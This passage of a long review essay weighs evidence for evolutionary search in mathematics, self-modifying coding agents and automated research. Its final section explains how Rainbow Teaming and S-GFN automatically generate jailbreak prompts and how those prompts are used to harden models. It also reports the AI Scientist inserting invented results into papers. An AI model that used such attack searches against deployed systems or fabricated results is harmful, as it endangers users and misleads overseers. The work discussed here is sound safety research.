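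The comparison's main weakness is that it includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because the experiments were expensive. ShinkaEvolve's results vary a good deal. In a separate circle-packing test with minimal instructions, it reached its published score in one of three runs. Repeating the comparison could change several rows of the table, though Gideoni and colleagues had already adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour because its defaults were not competitive.

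### How much depends on the set-up

Results on the same circle-packing test also depend on the prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. The simple methods scored slightly worse with the hints. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote them to correct that system's particular mistakes. If one system gets a prompt like this and its rival gets a plain one, researchers could credit the search with gains that came from human-written hints.

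Changing the problem itself had a larger effect. For a function f, let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. Under the uncertainty inequality, the product of A(f) and the same quantity for f's Fourier transform is at least some constant C for a certain class of functions. The exact value of C is unknown, but every valid function gives an upper limit on it. AlphaEvolve lowered the limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting the coefficients of a short sum of polynomials, and the three cheaper searches found the same value.

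Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed four more terms. With the same $20 budget, every method they tested reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. A poor formulation can also hold back every method. When they capped the radius in circle packing at 0.1, below what the best packings use, all three methods stopped at the same score of 2.514.

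Much of the credit for results like these belongs to the people who chose the formulations. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) covers 67 problems and, by Gideoni and colleagues' account, reports that a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

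Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems perform only a confined form of open-ended search, because they do not change the parts of a problem that matter most. This is a reason to do more research on open-endedness, but it also means that open-endedness has contributed less to current results than the systems' developers suggest.

### Agent design, Kaggle and optimisation contests

Gideoni and colleagues' first test outside mathematics was the design of agent scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer one question. Two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling each produced scaffolds for AIME competition problems. Each method's best scaffold was chosen by its score on the 2024 competition and then tested on the 2025 one. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every automated method. It fell by only about 5% for a hand-designed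 scaffold that sends the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, and this scaffold did better than all the automated ones.

The cause was mostly noise. Each scaffold answered only 30 questions, three times each, so the highest score among dozens of candidates was partly luck. With ten repetitions, a ShinkaEvolve run had a 49% chance of beating an independent-sampling run. Better evaluation made more difference than evolution did. When the researchers checked the most promising candidates from independent sampling more carefully before choosing, they found a better scaffold, which did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

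On ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions, each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Both simple methods included a step for fixing errors, because almost no program ran correctly at first. Building on earlier attempts mattered here, but AIDE's selection by score gave it no overall advantage over random selection.

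ShinkaEvolve did worst on ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten hard optimisation problems from programming contests. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat it on eight of the ten. The small budget may have hurt ShinkaEvolve, which sometimes edits a file where the simple methods write a complete program. Gideoni and colleagues also suspect that a strictly sequential search can commit too early to a poor approach.

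### The kissing number and larger budgets

The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the strongest evidence for AlphaEvolve, which found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The $20 searches fell far below the old record, with both simple methods finding 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve also did better than all of them on sums and differences of sets.

Part of the reason may be that, on many such problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that improve an existing construction. Each new program gets the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The simple methods had five minutes per program and often tried to specify the spheres' positions directly. Passing on the best construction is a form of selection by score, so selection may matter for the kissing number problem.

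But AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger. Davis asked its developers to publish the computing and human time used for each result, the number of attempts with different settings, and the same information for the problems on which it found nothing new. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 problems and improved on it for about 20%, but these shares do not show how much computing or human time each improvement took. A fair test would give sequential sampling the same budget and the same chance to improve the best construction found so far.

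Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite later work by Google DeepMind on formal proofs, which a computer can check. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. This is stronger evidence because Google DeepMind also developed AlphaEvolve.

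Other researchers do find benefits from better search. *SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses cheap models to write most of the programs and an expensive one occasionally. It keeps up to 50 programs in an archive modelled on MAP-Elites. Across 176 tasks, the system matched or outperformed methods that relied on an expensive model, at up to 80% lower cost. Ha and colleagues report that their ablations support keeping diverse candidates. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another evolutionary system, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets.

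Most of these results compare evolutionary systems with each other, so they show mainly that some work better than others. A system can beat ShinkaEvolve and still do no better than sequential sampling. The *SPECEVO* ablations are more relevant, but they have the usual weakness that the rest of the system was built to work with the archive.

### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on mathematical problems and programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels exactly matched a person's for about three quarters of a sample of edits.

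The most common type of edit was tuning numerical constants, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that brought in an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high for those that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient. About 30% of the lines of code the searches added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

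Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement could have come from tuning alone. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust their constants, with only 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, the evolutionary search finished at 0.521, and tuning a program from earlier in the run raised that program's score to 0.886.

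So late in a mathematical run, a tuning method that needs little compute can often replace further evolution. MadEvolve, the cosmology system, already tunes each new program's constants separately. The tuning experiment does not show that the whole search was unnecessary, because evolution had produced the programs being tuned. But the median line of descent from the starting program to the best one was only six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming contests, so a simple sequential method could plausibly make the same progress.

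Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated the prompts behind 36 improvements, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the improved program's score. They take this as evidence that the improvements are broadly reproducible. But the figure is hard to interpret because the parent program may already have scored that much.

On the contest problems, two of the four systems often chose programs that scored higher on the public tests but no better on the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's search raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606.

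### OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication

General reasoning models, another point of comparison, have made much larger mathematical discoveries than AlphaEvolve. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. By 2024, decades of research had reduced the best known value to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and in November it published another showing that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

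*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how the November proof works. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network becomes smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist. Several outside researchers have re-proved the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents an explicit algorithm.

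The exponent concerns very large matrices, so these proofs do not replace AlphaEvolve's result. For n-by-n matrices, the November proof shows that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4-by-4 matrices that is only 12, which leaves open whether AlphaEvolve's 48 is the best possible.

OpenAI has disclosed a little about how it produced the collection that includes both proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October results came from an internal frontier model and used, on average, about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Chinese news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (凤凰网, 2026) says that after the November additions, the collection's notes still gave an average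 of about three hours and named an unreleased model as the main source.

None of these accounts mentions an archive or an evolutionary loop, but they do not settle how the 9/4 proof was produced, because an average can hide large differences. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that one of the most important October results, on the Riemann zeta function, came from outside OpenAI's standard procedure, and they suspect that it took far more than three hours. They also found that OpenAI had published prompts for only ten results. They infer that the average result cannot have involved a swarm of 10,000 agents. Population search therefore looks unlikely for most of the collection but remains possible for the 9/4 proof.

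Failed attempts matter here too. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them by October. If the failures took as long as the successes, each result took about 32 hours of compute, not three. For an earlier set of ten proofs in August, OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each but, as Willison (2026) pointed out, didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on.

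Even at 32 hours per result, a general model working mostly without a visible evolutionary search has achieved far more in mathematics than AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve usually looks for an object, such as an arrangement of spheres, that an evaluator can score. Most of the general model's results are of a kind that this method cannot produce. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples, where finding one object settles the question, among the 372 October results. The rest were mostly general proofs, and a half-finished proof has no obvious score for a search to improve.

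The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because OpenAI's system of late 2026 is far stronger than the Gemini 2.0 models that AlphaEvolve used in 2025. The same internal model might do even better inside an evolutionary loop. OpenAI could test this by running it on the same problems with the same budget, once as a single agent and once with an archive of its earlier attempts.

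## Self-improving agents and automated research systems

AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs but not its own code. Some researchers have applied the search to the AI agent that runs it, hoping that each improvement will make the next one easier to find. If this worked on frontier systems, it would raise g, the yearly rate of progress, rather than give a one-off saving. OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI agents already do a growing share of their research, so it matters how much open-ended methods have contributed to those agents.

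### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

Their system, the DGM, evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

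1. Pick a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent studies a log of its own work on the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the very best agents attempt another 140.
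5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

MAP-Elites keeps only the best solution found for each cell, but the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) never removes agents from its archive. A weak agent can therefore become a parent much later.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but the same agent reached only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours agents that scored well partly by luck. The SWE-bench figure is probably inflated for the same reason, but less so because it comes from 200 tasks.

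The evolved agents could view part of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from using more compute on each task.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the evolved agents to new models and benchmarks:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
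| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements clearly weren't specific to one model. But the first row also shows how poor the starting agent was, since a newer Claude did no better with it than the old one had. Zhang and colleagues kept the starting agent simple to leave room for improvement. Anthropic reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified when it released this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, using a hand-written agent that also had just two tools. The test sets differ somewhat, but the DGM seems mostly to have rediscovered techniques that human engineers already knew. Its developers report that it matched the best verified open-source agent and fell short of the best closed ones.

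It was also expensive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, by the paper's estimate, around $22,000 in model fees.

### Testing the archive and the self-modification

In one ablation, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified themselves. Scores rose early and then levelled off well below those of the full system. This is the best evidence that the DGM's improvements compound, because it suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. That link is still partly an assumption, since repairing other people's software doesn't test whether an agent can decide which feature it needs next. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' announcement, treats the link as established.

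The other ablation removed the archive, so the system always modified its latest working version. One bad change could then hold back every later version, and the system did worse than the full DGM on both benchmarks. Most engineers would instead go back to the best version so far, and an equal-budget test of the archive should let the baseline do the same.

Some evidence suggests that the archive would beat even this stronger baseline. The line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored below their parents, and a system that only modified its best agent would have abandoned both. However, the scores are noisy. For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, the standard error on 60 tasks is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6 percentage points, so an agent that scores slightly below its parent might just have been unlucky and be no worse. Gideoni and colleagues' equal-budget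 tests, in which a hand-designed scaffold beat the evolved ones, are another reason for caution.

The DGM changed how Claude was used but not its weights, so it could never exceed what Claude could do with an ideal scaffold. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models, but they left this for future work because training is expensive. The DGM's agents could not change the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents or how the archive was maintained. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the self-modification procedure itself editable and improves performance in several domains.

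### The Mendel Gödel Machine

One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges a potential parent by the combined record of the agent and all its descendants, since a mediocre agent can have excellent offspring. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this rule and changed what an agent looks at before it rewrites itself. Earlier systems showed it a single failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine has two further options:

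- **Comparing tasks.** The agent studies its attempts at two different tasks and looks for a fault common to both.
- **Comparing lineages.** The agent studies its own attempt at a task alongside an attempt by an agent from another branch of the family tree, and adapts whatever the other agent did better.

Comparing tasks can help an agent narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a task depends on five features of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in five. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those features, a guess between those two is right half the time. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it relies on sound evidence. If the two failures had different causes, comparing them would send the agent looking in the wrong place.

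The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. Both systems began with the same agent and got 200 task evaluations and 24 self-modifications.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
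| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine beat its predecessor by three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the noise. Its lead of about nine tasks on Polyglot is more convincing. The last two rows also matter because the agents had not evolved on those benchmarks. The Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, far less than the DGM's two weeks.

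Removing the comparison between lineages cut the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 74.6%. An agent can make this comparison only if the archive holds several distinct lineages, so the drop is the most direct evidence from these systems that a varied population helps. It isn't conclusive, because the reduced version scored slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Either the parts interact in unexpected ways or a difference of a few points means little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited their number of independent runs.

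A year of ordinary model development seems to have raised SWE-bench scores more than the DGM's 80 rounds of self-modification did. Before any evolution, a small open model in 2026 solved 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on. The DGM's best agent in 2025 solved 50%, using a much more expensive model. However, the two systems started from different agents, and newer models may have seen some of these public tasks during training.

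Keeping and using past results can help an agent without evolutionary selection, as the sequential sampling in Gideoni and colleagues' tests showed. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides another example with a single agent that logs every program it has tried and keeps short notes on what worked and why. Before writing the next program, it can consult up to five earlier programs or results. The agent improves its solutions to a problem, not its own code. At matched cost on 49 computer-science problems, it scored 16% higher than the best of three evolutionary systems with one cheap model and 21% higher with another. The evolutionary systems ran with default settings, which may have lowered their scores.

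### The AI Scientist

Self-improving coding agents automate one part of AI research. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the DGM project, has also tried to automate a whole study, from the idea to the finished paper. Chris Lu and colleagues introduced *The AI Scientist* in August 2024. It begins with working machine-learning code supplied by people, then takes five steps:

1. A language model proposes research ideas one at a time, with its archive of earlier ideas in view, and rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility.
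2. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
3. A coding agent modifies the supplied code, runs experiments and plans further ones from the results.
4. The model writes the paper.
5. An automated reviewer scores the paper by the standards of a machine-learning conference.

The archive of ideas and the novelty check come from open-endedness research. The steps after them form a conventional pipeline, which produced a paper for about $15.

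Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Some papers contained invented results or leftover placeholder text, and the typical paper cited only five sources. The system also rated well-known techniques as novel, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data. This may be the most serious fault for an open-ended system, because an archive can't accumulate new ideas if the system can't distinguish them from existing ones.

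Yamada and colleagues released The AI Scientist-v2 in April 2025. Unlike the first version, it doesn't need code written by people. It explores experiments as a tree, extending promising branches and repairing or abandoning broken ones. Like open-ended search, it keeps several lines of work going, but it aims for one good result rather than a varied collection.

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. One paper received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed. The result is modest because people had chosen the three papers from a larger number, workshops accept far more submissions than main conferences do, and Sakana AI judged that none of the three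 met the main conference's standard. One accepted paper is also too little evidence to tell whether the tree search or the newer language models helped.

In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a more recent and better test of searching over ideas. They argue that evolutionary coding agents spend too much effort on low-level edits. Their system has a language model compare strong and weak programs, name the ideas that might explain the difference, and add or remove those ideas in new programs. They also prove that the programs must vary, because if every program in a search contains both of two ideas or neither, the scores can't be used to tell which one matters.

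ExpEvolve's main baseline was Gideoni and colleagues' sequential sampling, the simple method that had been competitive with ShinkaEvolve. Each method could evaluate 200 programs on each of 11 mathematical tasks, and ExpEvolve did better in most settings. It also improved another automated research system on six machine-learning tasks. The budgets weren't fully equal, because the limit of 200 doesn't cover the extra model calls that ExpEvolve uses to label programs with ideas. Still, this is some of the better evidence that deliberate exploration adds something beyond simple repetition.

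### Automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest claims about automated research now come from the companies that build frontier models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour.

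OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the success rates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't reflect only better agents.

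Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index does not measure how often that work succeeds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. One Claude model investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

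In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the tasks, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. No category of work reached full autonomy. Claude also did the rating, so the 26% could be too high or too low. The figure also doesn't measure progress, since a company could automate a quarter of its tasks and speed up very little if the remaining ones were the bottleneck.

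METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

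### Whether the companies credit open-ended methods

OpenAI's September report attributes the change to coding agents and does not mention archives, novelty search or evolutionary loops. The November report also attributes the acceleration to coding agents, and Anthropic's index credits Claude. By the companies' own accounts, the acceleration comes from stronger general-purpose agents.

These accounts are weaker evidence than they look, because neither company's measure could detect an evolutionary loop. OpenAI counts whether an agent finished a task, and Anthropic rates how much of the task Claude did. If a researcher told an agent to set up an evolutionary search for a faster kernel, both figures would include the work but not show that it used evolutionary search. But OpenAI wrote its report to explain how agents contribute to research, so it would probably have mentioned archives or evolutionary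 loops if they had played a major part.

The agents' work also suggests that open-ended search played a small part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. In OpenAI's September data, agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. Very little of their output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Open-ended search is supposed to help most with finding promising new directions, the kind of work OpenAI's agents did least.

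### Influence and measured effect

Open-endedness research has influenced how researchers think about self-improving AI. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the MAP-Elites paper, is a senior author of the DGM and worked on both versions of The AI Scientist. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats open-ended evolution as a major line of work on self-improving agents. It includes Live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools while working on a task. Engineers at the large companies surely know these papers, and some of the ideas may have reached their products. But giving a coding agent better tools or several attempts is an obvious step that people had taken before the DGM.

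The measured effect is much smaller. The DGM reached the second grade of evidence because its gains appeared on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest coding models of its day. However, its developers say they did not deploy the evolved agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine's results come from a small model and from transfers to other open models. Neither system has a documented role in the research automation that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

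Under METR's estimate, doubling the earlier pace adds 365 days of progress at the old rate each year, and AI assistance would account for 80% of them, or 292 days. If open-ended methods were responsible for even 1% of that assistance, they would add about three days of progress a year, compared with a one-off 1.6 days for AlphaEvolve's kernel at tenfold yearly growth. The two figures are not quite comparable, because METR's pace includes gains from more compute. No published evidence establishes what share of the assistance comes from open-ended methods, and the best-supported estimate of their measured contribution to research automation at these two companies is close to zero.

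## Hardening models with diverse adversarial test cases

The case for open-ended search now depends heavily on its safety uses. The most direct is red teaming, which means attacking a model to find inputs that make it behave unsafely. Developers can then train the model to refuse those inputs.

This training needs varied failures, because a model that learns to refuse one kind of attack may still fall for others. A search optimized only for success tends not to find them, since it can keep repeating whatever worked. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker with PPO. About 92% of its 1,024 prompts drew unsafe answers from a small model. The successful prompts amounted to only three distinct attacks, so training on all of them would mostly teach the model to refuse those three.

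### How Rainbow Teaming fills its archive

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built their search for attacks on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found for each cell of a grid. One side of their grid lists ten kinds of harm and the other ten styles of attack, so the archive holds up to 100 prompts. Each round has five steps:

1. Pick a parent prompt at random from the archive. Separately, pick a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
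2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the parent to fit that cell, first for the kind of harm and then for the style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Send it to the model under test.
5. Have another language model, the judge, compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. If the new response is more unsafe, the new prompt takes the cell.

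The judge compares responses instead of scoring them because a score has a maximum. Once a prompt reached that maximum, the search could no longer distinguish it from a better one.

Unlike standard MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before creating the prompt, which stops the mutator from missing whole categories. But nearly identical prompts can end up in different cells, so a full grid doesn't guarantee varied attacks. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 3, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

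After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small Meta model, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses, according to GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 81% of a sample, nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another (83%). Up to 66% of the prompts from one set of archives also worked within four tries on GPT-4o, a frontier model at the time, although the search had never used it.

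### What the archive adds to the search

To test the value of the archive, Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version that wrote every prompt from scratch instead of modifying an earlier one. It found fewer successful attacks. A version that modified prompts only within their own cells also found fewer, which suggests that an attack developed for one category often helps with another.

The paper shows the safety results of this ablation only as curves, but it gives figures for a different problem, finding trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong. There the full method filled 97% of the cells with an average quality of 0.91, while the version without stepping stones filled 90% with an average quality of 0.79. The full method's questions were also more varied.

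Reusing earlier prompts clearly helps, though the reduced version does fairly well without it. Neither ablation tests whether the search has to select the best earlier prompts. Random selection did about as well in Gideoni and colleagues' code-search experiments, and the same could be true here.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, a method that refines attacks on one specified harmful behaviour at a time. With the same mutator, PAIR produced 14 successful prompts covering 11 of 100 behaviours, and Rainbow Teaming produced 66 covering 41. These counts come from the safety classifier Llama Guard, while a second classifier found one success for PAIR and eight for Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming did better under both, but the number of failures found depends heavily on how failure is defined.

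### The hardening experiment

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the attacks as training data. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts, and set aside 300 from three archives for testing. They used a larger Llama model to write safe refusals to the other 1,200, then trained Llama 2-chat 7B on those refusals.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
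| Success of held-out attacks, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of held-out attacks, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of a fresh search | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The 0.3% means that about one of the 300 held-out prompts still worked. The hardened model had not been trained on these prompts, but they came from the same search as its training prompts, with the same mutator and grid, against the same original model. They were therefore a limited test of how it handles new attacks.

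The 39% comes from running the whole search again with the hardened model as its target. This is the better test because real attackers also change their approach when their first attempts fail. The 39% is the share of prompts that work after 2,000 rounds of this search, whereas the first percentage is the share of a fixed list of prompts that still work. With a full archive, 39% means that the search still found a successful attack for about 39 of the 100 combinations of harm and style.

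The fall from 92% to 39% is still a large improvement, and greater capability can't explain it, because both capability scores fell slightly. A separate helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513, but it doesn't directly measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, the usual side effect of training only on refusals.

These figures are dated because they describe a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the hardening result belongs to the third grade of evidence. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating search and training over several rounds would make the model more robust, but they didn't test this. They also didn't train a second copy of the model on 1,200 attacks from a simpler method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the archive's variety.

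### Attacks from outside the grid

In 2026, Kwon and colleagues made such a comparison on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They hardened copies of it on prompts from several attack methods and measured how well each method worked on each copy.

Their own method, S-GFN, gets its variety from the training objective instead of a grid. An ordinary attacker learns to produce whichever prompt earns the most reward. S-GFN's attacker learns to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so a prompt with a reward of 0.6 should come up two thirds as often as one with 0.9. For two prompts y₁ and y₂, with rewards R and probabilities π under the attacker, training minimises

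[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²,

which is zero when the probabilities have the same ratio as the rewards. Earlier methods of this type, called GFlowNets, had to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts, which made training unstable.

| Attack method | Success on original model | After hardening with Rainbow Teaming | After hardening with S-GFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
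| PPO | 92% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 64% | 0.03% |
| S-GFN | 93% | 83% | 0.8% |

Rainbow Teaming's prompts protected the model against Rainbow Teaming and the repetitive PPO attacker, but did little against S-GFN. Kwon and colleagues attribute the method's poor performance in these tests to its predefined grid, which its attacks can't leave. Their explanation fits the general limit that a search on a fixed grid can only be as varied as the categories its designers thought of.

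The results have some weaknesses. S-GFN's developers ran the comparison, and the 64% varied widely between trials. The 66% for Rainbow Teaming is puzzling because the accompanying text describes its success rate as low. Since the experiment measures how well attacks transfer, S-GFN's 0.8% is more comparable to Samvelyan's 0.3% than to the 39% from a fresh search for attacks.

Kwon and colleagues also tried the attacks on newer models and counted the distinct attacks that worked. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Rainbow Teaming had 69, S-GFN had 90, and a simple baseline that shows a language model some examples and asks for more had 78. Rainbow Teaming and the baseline were nearly equal on Llama 3.2 3B (31 against 30), but Rainbow Teaming did better on Gemma 3 4B (31 against 24) and Qwen3 4B (15 against 4). Its advantage over the baseline is therefore small or absent on some recent models, though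 it might do better if its search targeted them directly.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) continues research on the grid approach. It compares its quality-diversity method with the original on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all far behind the frontier models of late 2026.

### Use in training Llama 3

Meta used Rainbow Teaming on a production model, Llama 3. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists the method among the techniques that generated adversarial examples for safety training. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), also reports that Meta used the method to evaluate and improve Llama 3's safety, and notes that the models were already part of Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. Many of the method's developers worked at Meta, so this was largely an in-house adoption.

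Rainbow Teaming therefore gets the top grade for evidence that it was used, but not for evidence of a measured effect. Meta's safety data came mainly from people working for outside vendors. Rainbow Teaming was one of several sources of synthetic examples, alongside carefully written prompts and guided changes to existing attacks. Meta gave no separate figure for its contribution. Without it, Meta would presumably have relied more on the other sources, and the difference it made could be anything from negligible to substantial.

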